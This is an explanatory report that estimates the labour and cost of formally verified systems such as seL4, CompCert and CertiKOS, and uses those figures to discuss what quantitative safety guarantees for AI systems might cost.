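# What past verified systems cost, and what that implies for guaranteed-safe AI budgets

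## Verified software, guaranteed-safe AI and how effort is counted

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that a system meets its specification, which states precisely, in a formal language, what the system must do or must never do. Most programmers instead test their software by running it on chosen inputs, which finds faults but doesn't show what happens on the inputs nobody tried. A proof covers every input, but it takes far more labour, so only a few large programs have one. The best known is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the innermost program of a computer, which shares out memory and processor time among the others). Another is CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into machine instructions.

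The builders of both systems kept some record of the labour. Those records have mattered to more people since Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, that AI systems should have quantitative safety guarantees, in the strongest case proofs like those written for the two systems. Anyone who wants to fund such guarantees, or require them by law, needs some idea of the cost, and finished verification projects are the obvious source for an estimate. Researchers disagree about how far the costs of verifying kernels and compilers apply to AI.

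### A proof about a small program

Gernot Heiser, a member of the seL4 team, uses a function that sorts a list of numbers to show how much a specification has to contain (Heiser (2025), *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, a blog post). Given the list [1, 0, 1], the function should return [0, 1, 1]. A first attempt at a specification might require the output to be a list of whole numbers, to be as long as the input, and to contain no number smaller than the one before it. A function that ignores its input and always returns 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to the right length, meets all three conditions. Requiring every number in the output to occur in the input rules out that function, but still allows [0, 0, 1] as an answer to [1, 0, 1]. The specification must also require each number to occur exactly as often in the output as in the input. Heiser did not try to write out that last condition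 even semi-formally, because he was sure he would get it wrong.

A simple sorting program takes the numbers from the input list one at a time and inserts each into a second list, which starts out empty. Each number goes directly in front of the first number larger than itself, or at the end if there is none. Proving that this works for lists of every length requires an invariant, a condition that must hold before and after every step. Here the invariant is that the second list is in order and the two lists together hold exactly the numbers of the original input, each as often as before. It holds at the start because the second list is empty and the first still contains all the numbers. At the end the first list is empty, so the second must hold all the original numbers in order, as the specification requires.

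We still have to show that no step can break the invariant. This produces proof goals, which are statements that somebody has to prove. One goal here is to show that inserting x into an ordered list, directly before the first number larger than x, leaves the list in order. The argument is short. Every number before x is at most x, because otherwise x would have gone in earlier. The number right after x is larger than x, and the numbers after that one are at least as large as it is.

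A verification engineer writes this argument in a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs people write, such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean. Once the proof assistant has checked every goal, the function is functionally correct, meaning that the code behaves only in ways its specification allows. The sorting function needs a handful of goals, while a large verification needs tens of thousands.

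In a real system, the specification and the code differ too much to connect in one step, so teams write intermediate descriptions. For sorting, the top description would specify only that the output is an ordered rearrangement of the input, a middle one would describe placing the numbers one by one, and the bottom one would be C code that moves numbers in memory. A refinement proof shows that a more detailed description behaves only as a more abstract one permits. If a programmer later switches to a faster sorting method, the top description can stay the same, but the old invariant no longer fits, so somebody has to find a new one and prove its goals. Repairing and extending proofs after the code or specification changes is called re-verification.

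### What a proof takes for granted

Security proofs have often failed to hold up. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) lists three ways they can fail: the logic is faulty, the assumptions are unrealistic, or the property does not mean what its authors thought it meant.

With a proof assistant, faulty logic is the smallest of these worries. Isabelle's designers kept the part of the program that users must trust small, and a separate tool can recheck the finished proof. *What the Proofs Assume*, the seL4 project's account of its assumptions, lists the consistency of the logic and the soundness of the checker, but as lesser concerns than its other entries.

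The seL4 proofs assume that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (for the ARM version) are correct, and that some 1,200 lines of boot code leave the kernel in a proper starting state. They also assume that the hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, and that no attached device overwrites the kernel's memory. The proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels in the model, which does not include timing. Further work can remove assumptions. Klein and colleagues' 2009 proof assumed a correct compiler, but a later automatic check of the machine code removed that assumption on some processors. No function can be left out by accident, because the whole proof fails unless every function the kernel can call has either a proof or an explicit assumption, as a reply on the seL4 forum, *Which code is verified?*, explains.

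A proof about a program also relies on the meaning of the programming language. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the factorial function, which multiplies the whole numbers from 1 to n, written almost identically in OCaml and Haskell. For n = 30, the Haskell version correctly returns 265252859812191058636308480000000, but the OCaml version returns 458793068007522304 because OCaml's ordinary integers have a fixed width and wrap around when a result grows too large. On a modern machine the two versions agree up to n = 20, so a tester who stopped there would have missed the difference. A proof that treated OCaml's integers as unlimited would be valid, but it would not describe the program that actually runs.

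The specification itself can also be wrong. A proof assistant would accept a valid proof that the cheating sort function meets the first three conditions, because no checker can detect that the person who wrote them wanted something else.

### Person-years, lines and what goes into the price

A person-year is one person's full-time work for a year, so four people working full-time for six months spend two person-years. A line of code is one line of source code, excluding blank lines and comments. The labour per line depends a good deal on which labour and which lines are counted as part of the project.

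Klein and colleagues put seL4's kernel and proof together at 22.7 person-years, or $362 per line. This is a first-time cost, which includes making the tools, libraries and methods along the way. About nine of those person-years went into general tools, proof automation and libraries that a later project could reuse. Leaving them out, at the same cost per person-year, lowers the figure to about $218 per line. The team also estimated that a new kernel of the same sort, built with the same methods, would take 8 person-years, or $127 per line. This is a repeat cost, which assumes that the tools, libraries and methods already exist. The first-time cost is nearly three times as high. It is also the more reliable figure because it rests on completed work, though the team describes many of the underlying figures as rough, conservative estimates, while the repeat cost is a forecast.

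Which lines are counted has a smaller effect. *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts 8,700 lines of C in the kernel, of which the proof covers 7,500. Dividing by 7,500 instead of 8,700 raises any cost per line by 16 per cent.

Many comparisons between projects use the proof-to-code ratio, the number of lines of proof for each line of code. The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives 23 for seL4. Heiser gives 19 because he leaves out proof text that a tool generated. His main objection is that the ratio also depends on how much a project proves. When the sorting function's specification goes from three conditions to five, the proof grows but the code stays the same. A project may therefore have a low ratio because its method is efficient or because it proved very little.

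### World model, safety specification, verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed-safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, which three components together produce. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides auditable evidence that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model. Their proposal doesn't specify how developers build the AI system, which can be as opaque as today's neural networks as long as the verifier can produce this evidence.

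One of their examples is an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires it to reject sequences that someone could use to make pathogens or poisons, and to accept useful ones. The world model has to relate molecular structure to disease. The verifier has to show that the risk of harmful use for a given sequence stays below a set bound.

seL4 can be described in the same terms. Its specification states what each kernel call may do, its verifier is mostly Isabelle, and its world model is a formal description of C and of the processor. Engineers designed the processor and wrote manuals for it. Kernel projects have never had to pay for a model of something nobody designed, such as human physiology. seL4's cost records are therefore most relevant to guaranteed-safe proposals that concern software. Dalrymple and colleagues include one such proposal, which is to replace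 the faulty programs that infrastructure runs on with new ones that come with proofs.

A full proof is the strongest guarantee in the framework, but weaker ones are allowed. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. The lower levels consist of increasingly systematic testing. At levels 6 and 7, the verifier would cover every possible input if it ran forever. Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time. Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and includes formal proofs, for which the bound is zero. Level 10 also requires a proof concise enough for people to read and check. The formal definition of guaranteed-safe AI admits guarantees that hold only in the limit of unlimited computation, but Dalrymple and colleagues want level 8 or above for strong guarantees.

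All of these guarantees are relative to the world model, and a calculation in the same paper shows how errors in that model weaken them. Suppose the specification covers n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system with a perfect proof then meets its specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand, and 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million. More work on the proof does not raise the bound, so a budget that covers only proof can leave the weakest part of the guarantee unimproved.

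### Why the proposals need a price

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification is "often hard to produce, even for relatively simple computer programs", and that verifying even simple properties of software takes highly specialised labour. They expect AI systems to take over much of that labour.

They also discuss cost, which they call a "safety tax". If a safety measure is expensive, developers have a reason to skip it, and thorough testing has to be paid for again with every new AI system. They argue that verification could avoid this because specifications and proof methods, once developed, could be reused for later systems at a much lower marginal cost. For comparison, the seL4 team expected a second project to cost roughly a third as much as the first, but that estimate was for a similar kernel verified by people who already knew how to do it.

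In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark argued that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. How much such a law would demand of developers depends heavily on what a bound costs to produce. Funders face the question of cost on a smaller scale. In 2026 the British research agency ARIA, which has a programme in this field, asked on its *Safeguarded AI* page which are the most ambitious security-critical systems that anyone can verify today. The programme had by then moved closer to the kind of work done on kernels and compilers. An ARIA interview of November 2025 describes a turn from controlling physical machinery towards a broader toolkit that includes software and hardware verification.

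There are three competing views on what verification is likely to cost. Some people think past costs are the right guide, and Heiser wrote in April 2025 that he didn't expect anyone to verify anything really like seL4 at significantly lower cost soon. Others, including Kleppmann, think AI-assisted proving will make proofs cheap. In this approach, language models or agents built on them write proofs, and a proof assistant checks them. A third group expects writing specifications and keeping proofs up to date to account for most of the cost, however cheap or expensive the proofs themselves become.

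## The case for budgeting from past projects, starting with seL4's accounts

Forecasts of verification costs leave out any work the forecaster didn't think of, which is the first reason to budget from past projects instead. The labour costs of a finished project include its false starts, the work caused by missing tools and the proofs that had to be redone.

The seL4 team's own forecasts show the risk of budgeting on expected savings. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) put the cost of verified software at about twice that of ordinary software, and hoped that automation would close the gap "in the near future". In a 2016 post on his blog microkerneldude, *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff*, Heiser was confident of closing it within a few years. By 2025 he no longer expected the cost of verifying a system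 like seL4 to fall much soon, and in *seL4* (2026) he wrote that only highly reusable software can justify the effort of the original proof. If his later view is right, a funder budgeting for a new kernel in 2014 would have done better to use the recorded labour than to count on the price halving.

Budgeting from past projects needs good records, and seL4's are the most detailed published for any finished verification project. A funder can adjust them for a different project, as long as each adjustment has a stated reason.

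### Where the person-years went

Klein and colleagues break the labour down by task. They counted some of it week by week for each contributor and estimated the rest.

| Task | Person-years | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel prototype in Haskell, with design and testing | 2 | rough estimate |
| Kernel in C | 0.2 | rough estimate |
| General frameworks, proof tools and libraries | 9 | rough estimate |
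| Abstract and executable specifications | 0.5 | rough estimate |
| First refinement proof (abstract to executable) | 8 | rough estimate |
| Second refinement proof (executable to C) | 3 | rough estimate |
| Fast path | 0.4 | counted |
| Integrity | 0.6 | counted |
| Confidentiality, with the changes it required | 3.4 | counted |
| Machine code matches C code | 2 | rough estimate |
| Description language for system set-up, with proof | 2 | counted |

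The kernel itself took only 2.2 person-years. The programmers first wrote it in Haskell, in a restricted style that a tool could translate into Isabelle, and then rewrote it by hand in C in about two months. A team in Karlsruhe had spent about 6 person-years on Pistachio, a related kernel with no proof. SLOCCount, a program that estimates development effort from the number of lines of code, gives 4 person-years for seL4. Klein and colleagues conclude that writing the kernel twice saved labour.

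The correctness proof took 20.5 person-years. The largest single item, at nine person-years, was general-purpose tools and theory that had little to do with seL4 itself, such as a formal account of how C programs use memory, a translator from C into Isabelle, and proof automation.

The two specifications took only seven months. The abstract specification describes what each kernel call does, and the executable one, which came from the Haskell prototype, describes how the kernel does it. For example, the abstract specification lets the kernel schedule any thread (a strand of a running program) that is ready to run, while the executable one has it search a set of queues in order of priority.

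The first refinement proof, which connects these two specifications, took 8 person-years. About 80 per cent of that went into proving more than 150 invariants, conditions that had to hold after every operation in the kernel. One of them requires that every reference the kernel might use leads to an object of the expected type. Klein and colleagues' 2009 paper explains that for most of the kernel such conditions are easy to prove, often automatically. The difficult operations were deleting an object and reusing its memory for an object of another type. To show that these are safe, the team had to prove that no reference to the old object remains, which required a long chain of further invariants about which objects refer to which.

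The step from the executable specification to C took less than 3 person-years. The Haskell code was deliberately close to C, so the team had already done most of the hard reasoning before it reached the C code and had no new invariants to prove there.

The later rows cover extensions to the proof. The fast path is a hand-optimised shortcut for passing messages between programs, the kernel's most frequent job. One experienced engineer verified it part-time over seven months. Two people at different institutions did the machine-code proof over 20 months alongside other work, so its figure is less certain. The last row covers a language for describing what each program may access when the system starts.

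These items total about 31 person-years, and the team rigorously counted only about a fifth of them. The published prices per line rest on the kernel and the correctness proof, and the effort for both was entirely estimated. "Measured" is therefore too strong a word for past costs, although these are estimates of finished work. They are probably too high if anything, since Klein and colleagues report that their counts for integrity and confidentiality improved on the conservative estimates they had published before.

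Work on the kernel and its correctness proof ran from April 2005 to July 2009 and averaged the equivalent of about five people working full-time.

### From person-years to dollars per line

The price per line is person-years times the cost of a person-year, divided by the number of lines. Anyone who knows the number of lines can therefore work out the labour rate behind the first-time price of $362 and the repeat price of $127.

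The 2009 paper reports 8,700 lines of C, and its authors used that number in their own cost comparison. At $362 per line, the code cost $3.15 million, or about $138,700 per person-year over the 22.7 person-years. At $127 per line, it cost $1.10 million, or about $138,100 per person-year over the 8 person-years. Allowing for rounding, both prices come from the same rate of about $139,000 per person-year.

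The most likely rate is $139,000, because the team itself used a count of 8,700 lines. The match between the two rates does not confirm that count, since they would match with any other count too. The rate would be about $120,000 with the 7,500 lines that the proof covers, about $136,000 with the 8,500 that Heiser gave in 2026, and about $148,000 with the 8,700 plus 600 lines of assembly code.

That is low for the full cost of employing a specialist. Jack Ganssle (2009), in *Getting it Right*, a column for embedded systems engineers, priced the same project at $200,000 per person-year, a "loaded" rate that covers overheads as well as pay. His rate is 17 years old, so a budget drawn up today should use the employer's current rate. The table below applies the implied rate, Ganssle's rate and $300,000, which is purely illustrative.

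| What the price covers | Person-years | At $139,000 | At $200,000 | At $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel without proof | 2.2 | $35 | $51 | $76 |
| Repeat, as the team estimated it | 8 | $127 | $184 | $276 |
| Kernel and proof without general tools | 13.7 | $218 | $315 | $472 |
| Kernel and proof, first-time cost | 22.7 | $362 | $522 | $783 |
| All the tasks the team listed | 31.2 | $498 | $717 | $1,076 |

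For other rates, each additional $10,000 per person-year adds $26 to the first-time cost per line and $9 to the repeat cost.

The estimate for repeating the work assumes a large saving beyond what reusing the tools would explain. Excluding the general tools, the specifications and proofs for seL4 took 11.5 person-years, and the team expected the same work on a new kernel to take 6. The saving of 5.5 person-years would have to come from experience, and nobody had yet measured how much experience saves. A cautious funder whose staff already have the tools would start from 13.7 person-years and treat 8 as the best case.

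The published prices are also less exact than they look. Klein and colleagues put the security proofs at $78 per line for 4.1 person-years of work. Over 8,700 lines, that implies a rate of about $166,000 per person-year. At the rate implied by the other two prices, the same work would have cost $65 per line.

### Other prices for the same project

Other figures in the literature on seL4 are 25 person-years, $700 per line and $200 to $400 per line, all for the same piece of work.

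The older figure is 25 person-years. Klein (2010), in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, uses it for the whole verification, including exploratory work and models later discarded, and assigns about 12 of the 25 to the kernel proof itself. Trustworthy Systems uses the same number for design, implementation and verification together. Toby Murray, who co-wrote the 2014 paper, told the seL4 mailing list in 2015 that people should now treat that paper as the authoritative source. Still, someone budgeting for a new kind of project might prefer the older total, because such a project will also discard some of its work.

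Klein's 2010 paper also gives $700 per line for the 25 person-years. Ganssle had reached the same price a year earlier by multiplying 25 to 30 person-years by $200,000 and dividing by the 7,500 verified lines. His lower estimate includes only 10 per cent more labour than the 2014 figure of $362 per line. The rest of the difference in price comes from a higher labour rate and a smaller line count.

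The range of $200 to $400 comes from Potts, Bourquin and colleagues (2014), in *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels*, a white paper by the defence company General Dynamics and NICTA, the Australian research institute that built seL4. They add $362 for correctness and $78 for security, then estimate that a similar project could now cost half as much, or about $200. The $400 is a rounded account of finished work, while the $200 is a forecast from two organisations that wanted customers for verified kernels. They also describe the $362 as the cost of the correctness proof, although about $35 of it paid for the kernel itself.

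In a 2016 post, Heiser put seL4's cost at less than $400 per line "not counting one-off investments" in tools and libraries. The $362 figure includes those investments, so $218 is the figure that fits his definition.

Since the labour varies so much less than the prices, person-years are the better unit to carry over to a new budget.

### The comparison with certified software

The seL4 team has often defended its costs by comparing them with those of software certified under the Common Criteria, an international security standard for computer products. By an industry rule of thumb, software certified at EAL6, the second-highest level, costs $1,000 per line. At that rate, seL4's 8,700 lines would cost $8.7 million, while the kernel and its proof cost $3.15 million. The proof also gives stronger assurance, since even EAL7, the highest level, does not require a formal link between the code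 and the model of its design.

The 2009 paper made the advantage look ten times larger by printing the rule as $10,000 per line, and it concluded that certifying seL4 would cost $87 million. Klein and colleagues corrected the figure in a 2014 footnote, calling it "an embarrassing typo", but it had already spread. In an October 2009 column, Ganssle reported that NICTA believed the figure was $10,000, and he attributed a figure of $1,000 to Green Hills, which sells a competing kernel.

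The corrected rule rests on little evidence. Klein's 2010 paper cites a 2004 conference talk by Bill Hart for it, and Ganssle cites the same talk for what Green Hills had spent. Heiser's 2023 lecture slides, *Verification and seL4*, also credit Green Hills. The "industry" rule therefore seems to come from one company's statement about one product. In 2009 the seL4 team described that product's certification as recent, so a 2004 figure must have been at least partly a forecast.

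The two prices also cover different work. According to Heiser's slides, the $1,000 covers design, implementation, evaluation and certification. The $362 covers design, implementation, proof and tool-building, but not certification. Klein conceded in 2010 that the comparison was "not entirely fair", because certification mostly concerns security properties and involves more than verification. But he argued that functional correctness is at least as hard to prove as any security property, and that verification is the most expensive part of certification.

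Even so, the comparison holds despite a fair amount of error. seL4 took 22.7 person-years, so it would reach $1,000 per line only if each person-year cost about $383,000. The comparison supports the limited claim that a proof need not cost more than the most demanding conventional assurance. However, few software projects buy that level of assurance, and according to Heiser's slides, the US National Security Agency stopped certifying products at EAL5 and above after 2010.

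For most developers, the relevant comparison is with ordinary software. Ganssle put typical firmware at $20 to $40 per line for the whole project, and seL4 without its proof falls in that range at $35. The proof made each line about ten times as expensive. The claim that verification only doubles the cost compares the team's estimate for repeating the project (8 person-years) with SLOCCount's estimate for a conventional kernel (4), and neither project took place. seL4 took 2.3 times as many person-years as the Karlsruhe team spent on Pistachio if general tools are excluded (13.7), and 3.8 times as many if they are included (22.7).

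### Why integrity took only seven months

After the correctness proof, the team proved that seL4 enforces integrity, meaning a program can change data only if the access policy allows it. This took 7.4 person-months, about 3 per cent of the effort of the correctness proof.

The saving comes from refinement. Because the C code can do only what the abstract specification permits, the team only had to show that the specification never violates integrity, and the result carried over to the code without further work. When both are written in the same notation, the specification is about a third as long as the C code, and it uses sets, lists and trees where the code uses pointers and bytes. Klein and colleagues estimate that a direct proof about the C code would have taken ten times the effort, though nobody has tried it.

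Confidentiality, the property that a program cannot learn another program's data without permission, was a harder case. The specification often leaves choices open, such as which ready thread the kernel runs next. If the C code made that choice based on one program's secret, it would still meet the specification, but other programs could infer the secret from the order in which threads ran. A proof about the specification alone could miss this leak.

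The team therefore rewrote the specification to remove the choices that programs could observe and updated the correctness proof to match, which took 18.5 person-months. Changing the scheduler took another 1.8 person-months, and the confidentiality proof itself took 20.4. Altogether, confidentiality took more than five times as much effort as integrity.

For a budget, this means that the first property takes a lot of labour and later ones can take much less, provided that refinement preserves them. The 7.4 person-months for integrity covered only the work added to a finished correctness proof. A project that wanted integrity alone would need more, because it would have to either prove functional correctness first or complete a much harder proof about the code. The saving also lasts only while the correctness proof still matches the code, which takes further labour whenever the kernel changes.

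### One small kernel, written to suit its proof

These accounts cover a single program of fewer than 10,000 lines. Experts designed it with the proof in mind and could rewrite whatever made the proof harder. Someone budgeting to verify different software has good reason to doubt that the costs will be similar.

The seL4 team shaped the kernel to suit the proof. The programmers worked in a restricted form of C, without "goto" statements, calls through function pointers or references to local variables. They kept interrupts off for most of the time the kernel runs, because each point where an interrupt can occur adds to the proof. During the first refinement the team made some 500 changes to the two specifications, about half to fix bugs and the rest to make the proof easier. During the second it found 144 defects in the C code and made 54 further changes purely to help the proof. Klein and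 colleagues call the freedom to make such changes essential to finishing in the time they had.

Some concessions reduced performance, which counts of person-years don't include. In 2014, Klein and colleagues reported that seL4's guaranteed maximum interrupt response time was roughly ten times what they thought its design could achieve. They accepted the delay because shortening it would have required proving many more difficult invariants. As of 2026, the proofs still apply only to seL4 running on a single processor core.

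A price per line taken only from projects that succeeded also leaves out the chance of paying for a proof that is never completed. Verisoft XT, a German project, set out to prove the correctness of Microsoft's Hyper-V, a commercial program for running several operating systems on one machine. It gave up that goal and demonstrated some of its techniques on a small, idealised substitute.

Programmers can design new software to be verified, as they did with seL4. This includes the replacements for infrastructure software that Dalrymple and colleagues propose. That partly answers the objection to budgeting from past projects, which is stronger for attempts to verify software that already exists.

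A microkernel may also take unusually high effort per line to verify. Its parts depend heavily on one another, so an invariant about one part can involve all the rest. In 2010, Klein expected application code to be a better target for verification because it has clearer internal divisions. Heiser's 2016 post offers some support from a file system written in Cogent, a language his group designed for verification. Verifying two of the file system's operations, about 500 lines together, took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. Heiser warned against reading too much into such small pieces of code.

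The most important reply is that builders need not verify a whole system. Klein's 2010 paper describes a device that connects a terminal to either of two networks with different levels of secrecy and must never let information pass between them. It runs copies of Linux with about a million lines of code each, but the seL4 kernel confines them, so only about 2,000 lines outside the kernel have to be trusted. At $218 per line, seL4's price excluding general tools, proving those lines correct would cost $436,000, and proving a million lines would cost $218 million. When Klein wrote, the 2,000 lines had not yet been proved correct, although his group had used Isabelle to check the security of the overall design in three to four weeks.

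In *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018), members of the seL4 team describe how engineers rebuilt the system of an autonomous Boeing helicopter on seL4, with isolated components. In 2013, professional attackers had broken into the original software and could have crashed the aircraft. In a February 2017 flight of the rebuilt version, hostile camera software and a virus from a USB stick compromised some subsystems but could not affect the aircraft's safe operation. Boeing's own engineers did most of the rebuilding, which suggests that using a verified kernel takes much less specialised labour than verifying one.

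No one proved that the helicopter as a whole was secure, and the method works only where isolating components is enough to guarantee the desired property. Isolation can stop infected camera software from sending commands to the flight computer, but it cannot show that the legitimate commands are good ones. The same limit applies to the AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. A verified kernel could help guarantee that no order goes out without the screener's approval. seL4's costs are a reasonable starting point for pricing that guarantee, but they are no guide to the cost of proving that the screener approves the right orders.

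## What CompCert and defense-funded components cost

seL4's accounts describe a single kernel. If other verified systems took similar labour per line, a funder could treat seL4's figures as typical. If they took less, the reasons would help to show which kinds of software are cheaper to prove. CompCert, the verified C compiler, offers the best comparison because its developers also published their effort. Military agencies have paid for several other verified systems, but few of those come with usable labour figures.

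### CompCert at three stages

People who cite the effort behind CompCert give either 3 or 6 person-years. Both figures come from its developers, but they describe different versions. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), by project leader Xavier Leroy, reported 42,000 lines of Rocq (then called Coq) and about 3 person-years of work. Leroy's 2011 conference talk, *Verifying a compiler*, gave totals of 50,000 lines and 4 person-years. *CompCert* (Leroy, Blazy and colleagues, 2016) reported 100,000 lines and 6 person-years.

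The compiler had grown a good deal by then. A compiler works in passes, each translating the program into a form slightly closer to machine code. The 2009 version had 14 passes, produced code only for PowerPC processors and lacked some C features, including "goto". The 2016 version had 20 passes, handled almost all of the C99 standard and produced code for three processor families. It also had a verified parser, the part of a compiler that works out the structure of the source text.

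The later work looks faster. The first 42,000 lines took 3 person-years, or 14,000 lines per person-year, while the 50,000 lines added after 2011 took 2, or 25,000 lines per person-year. One likely reason is that the team could build on about 10,000 lines of shared groundwork, such as the formal account of machine arithmetic and memory. Another is that a tool generated the parser together with its proof. But the effort totals, 3 person-years for the first part and 5 overall, are round numbers. If each could be off by half a person-year, the two rates might be the same, at about 17,000 lines per person-year.

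Unlike the seL4 team, Leroy doesn't break down the labour by task. In his 2009 paper, he describes five years of work and thanks seven people for their contributions, so the 3 person-years must include a lot of part-time work.

The 42,000 lines include both the compiler and its proof, since the developers wrote both in Rocq, so the two have to be separated to calculate the labour per line of code. According to Leroy, 14 per cent of the lines define the compiler, 10 per cent define the languages it translates between, and 76 per cent are proof. That makes about 5,900 lines of compiler, at 0.51 person-years per thousand lines. seL4 took 2.6 person-years per thousand lines including the work on its general tools, and 1.6 excluding it. At $139,000 per person-year, the labour rate implied by seL4's published prices, CompCert would have cost about $71 per line, roughly a third of seL4's price excluding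 general tools.

The real gap is probably wider, because a line of Rocq's programming language is likely to do more than a line of C. If the same compiler would have needed twice as many lines in C, CompCert's labour would fall to about 0.26 person-years per thousand lines.

### What the compiler proof covers

If CompCert compiles a C program without reporting an error, its theorem guarantees that the machine code behaves only as the program allows. This makes it a refinement proof, like seL4's. Leroy and colleagues illustrate this with a program that adds the results of two functions, f and g, each of which prints its own name. C lets a compiler call them in either order, so the program may print "fg" or "gf". CompCert calls g first, which the proof allows because "gf" is a permitted output. If the C program has a fault, such as writing past the end of an array, the theorem doesn't guarantee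 what the machine code does.

In 2009, several parts of the compiler had no proof, including the parser and type-checker at one end and the assembler and linker, which produce the file that the machine runs, at the other. By 2016 the parser had a proof, but the other three still did not. Users also have to trust the tool that converts Rocq functions into OCaml code and the OCaml compiler that processes the result. CompCert's person-years therefore went into proving most of the translation, and proving the whole path from source file to running program would have taken more.

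Leroy thought the most delicate assumption was that the formal definitions of C and of the machine's language match the real languages. Sandrine Blazy, who worked on CompCert, told ETAPS, a European group of software conferences, that defining C realistically was one of the project's first challenges. The 2009 definition of the source language is only 1,100 lines long, but its length is a poor measure of how hard it was to write.

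Some independent evidence suggests that the proof was worth having. Leroy's slides quote a 2011 study by Yang, Chen and colleagues, who tested compilers with randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. CompCert's development version was the only compiler they tested in which they could not find a case of wrong machine code, after about six years of processor time.

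As with seL4, verification reduces performance as well as requiring labour. On PowerPC and ARM processors, code from the 2016 version of CompCert ran about 10 per cent slower than code from GCC, a standard compiler, at GCC's first optimisation level, and about 20 per cent slower than at its third.

### Why the compiler took less labour than the kernel

Leroy describes compilers as "complicated programs with a simple specification". seL4's specification has to define what every kernel call does, whereas CompCert's requires only that the output behave as the input allows. Once the developers have defined the languages, the same requirement applies to every pass.

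CompCert's choice of programming language also saved work. Part of the effort on seL4's general tools went into making it possible to reason about C code. CompCert's developers wrote the compiler as mathematical functions inside Rocq, which let them reason about it directly. But they had to rewrite textbook algorithms in an unfamiliar style, and the resulting program relies on OCaml to manage its memory. That is acceptable for a compiler but not for a kernel, which has to manage memory itself.

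A compiler is also easier to divide into parts that can be verified separately, because if every pass preserves the program's behaviour, so does the whole chain. Each of CompCert's passes needed between 1,500 and 3,000 lines of Rocq for its specification and proof. Most of the thinking in each proof goes into stating how the program before the pass corresponds to the program after it.

Register allocation, the pass that decides where to keep each variable, shows how this works. A processor has only a few registers, its fastest storage, so variables have to share them. Leroy's proof requires a variable's assigned place to hold its value only while the program may still use that value. If the proof required this at all times, two variables could never share a place. With the weaker condition, the rest of the proof is a routine check of each kind of instruction. seL4's invariants were harder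 to separate this way, because the safety of deleting one object depended on facts about references throughout the kernel.

The same pass uses a shortcut that kernels seldom can. Variables whose values the program needs at the same time must not share a register, and finding a good assignment under that rule is hard, but checking a proposed one is easy. CompCert therefore uses unverified code to find an assignment and a small verified checker to inspect it. If the check fails, the compiler stops with an error. Leroy points out that a compiler that always stopped with an error would count as verified, though it would be useless. A developer can rerun a failed compilation with different settings, but a kernel that halted whenever a check failed would take down the whole machine.

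CompCert's figures are therefore a better guide than seL4's for software that turns an input into an output, particularly if the output is easy to check. They are a poor guide for continuously running software whose parts all depend on the same changing data.

### CertiKOS and its two person-years

CertiKOS is a framework for building verified kernels, the best known of which is mC2. *Building Certified Concurrent OS Kernels* (Gu, Shao and colleagues, 2019) describes mC2 as 6,500 lines of C and assembly that can run on several processor cores at once. seL4's proofs cover only a single core. With several cores, one core can change data while another is using it, so the proof has to hold for every possible ordering of their steps. Some researchers had expected this to cost far more than verifying a single-core kernel.

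Gu and colleagues report that "the entire proof effort for supporting concurrency took less than two person-years", but that figure covers an extension of earlier work. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, a 2023 survey by Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, lists 1 person-year for mCertiKOS, a 3,000-line kernel from the same framework, and 2 for mC2. If mC2 needed all of the earlier work, its total effort is about 3 person-years, or 0.46 person-years per thousand lines.

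The framework reduces the labour by dividing the kernel into layers. One of the lowest layers contains a lock that gives each core a number and lets the cores in by turn. The team first proved that this code lets in only one core at a time. Proofs about higher layers could then treat taking the lock as a single step. Within a layer, the proof follows one core and represents the others by a list of the events they might cause, which lets the team use ordinary methods for sequential code.

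The CertiKOS team also saved labour by compiling its C code with a version of CompCert, a compiler that others had already verified, so the proofs carry over to assembly code.

The result is strong because Gu and colleagues also proved that every system call eventually returns. But it doesn't cover the code that starts the machine or some device drivers, including the disk driver, and mC2 has no verified storage system. The proof also assumes that all cores see certain memory operations in the same order, which is simpler than how the processors really behave. Gu and colleagues believe the proof would hold under a more accurate model, but they had not shown this.

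mC2 began in a large project funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and ran on an unmanned ground vehicle. The published labour covers the proof and not the vehicle, which makes it the most useful cost figure to have come out of DARPA's work on verified kernels.

### Military work without a price per line

DARPA's HACMS programme (High Assurance Cyber Military Systems) paid for the flights of the rebuilt Boeing helicopter. SMACCM, which Potts and colleagues describe as a DARPA-funded project to build a complete high-assurance system on seL4, was also aimed at a military drone. The developers' accounts describe the engineering and the test attacks but give no labour figure for the verified components. That figure could not be worked out from the whole programme's budget, which would also have to cover tools, integration, the attackers' time and the demonstration vehicles. Most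 of the software on those vehicles had no proof, so dividing the budget by all the lines on board would greatly understate the price of a verified line, while dividing it by the verified lines alone would greatly overstate it.

PROVERS, a more recent DARPA programme, is meant to produce tools that let ordinary software engineers design systems suited to proof and that reduce the work of repairing proofs. If it succeeds, proof will need less of the scarce specialist labour that all the figures here measure. This is still only an aim, so funders cannot yet base a budget on it.

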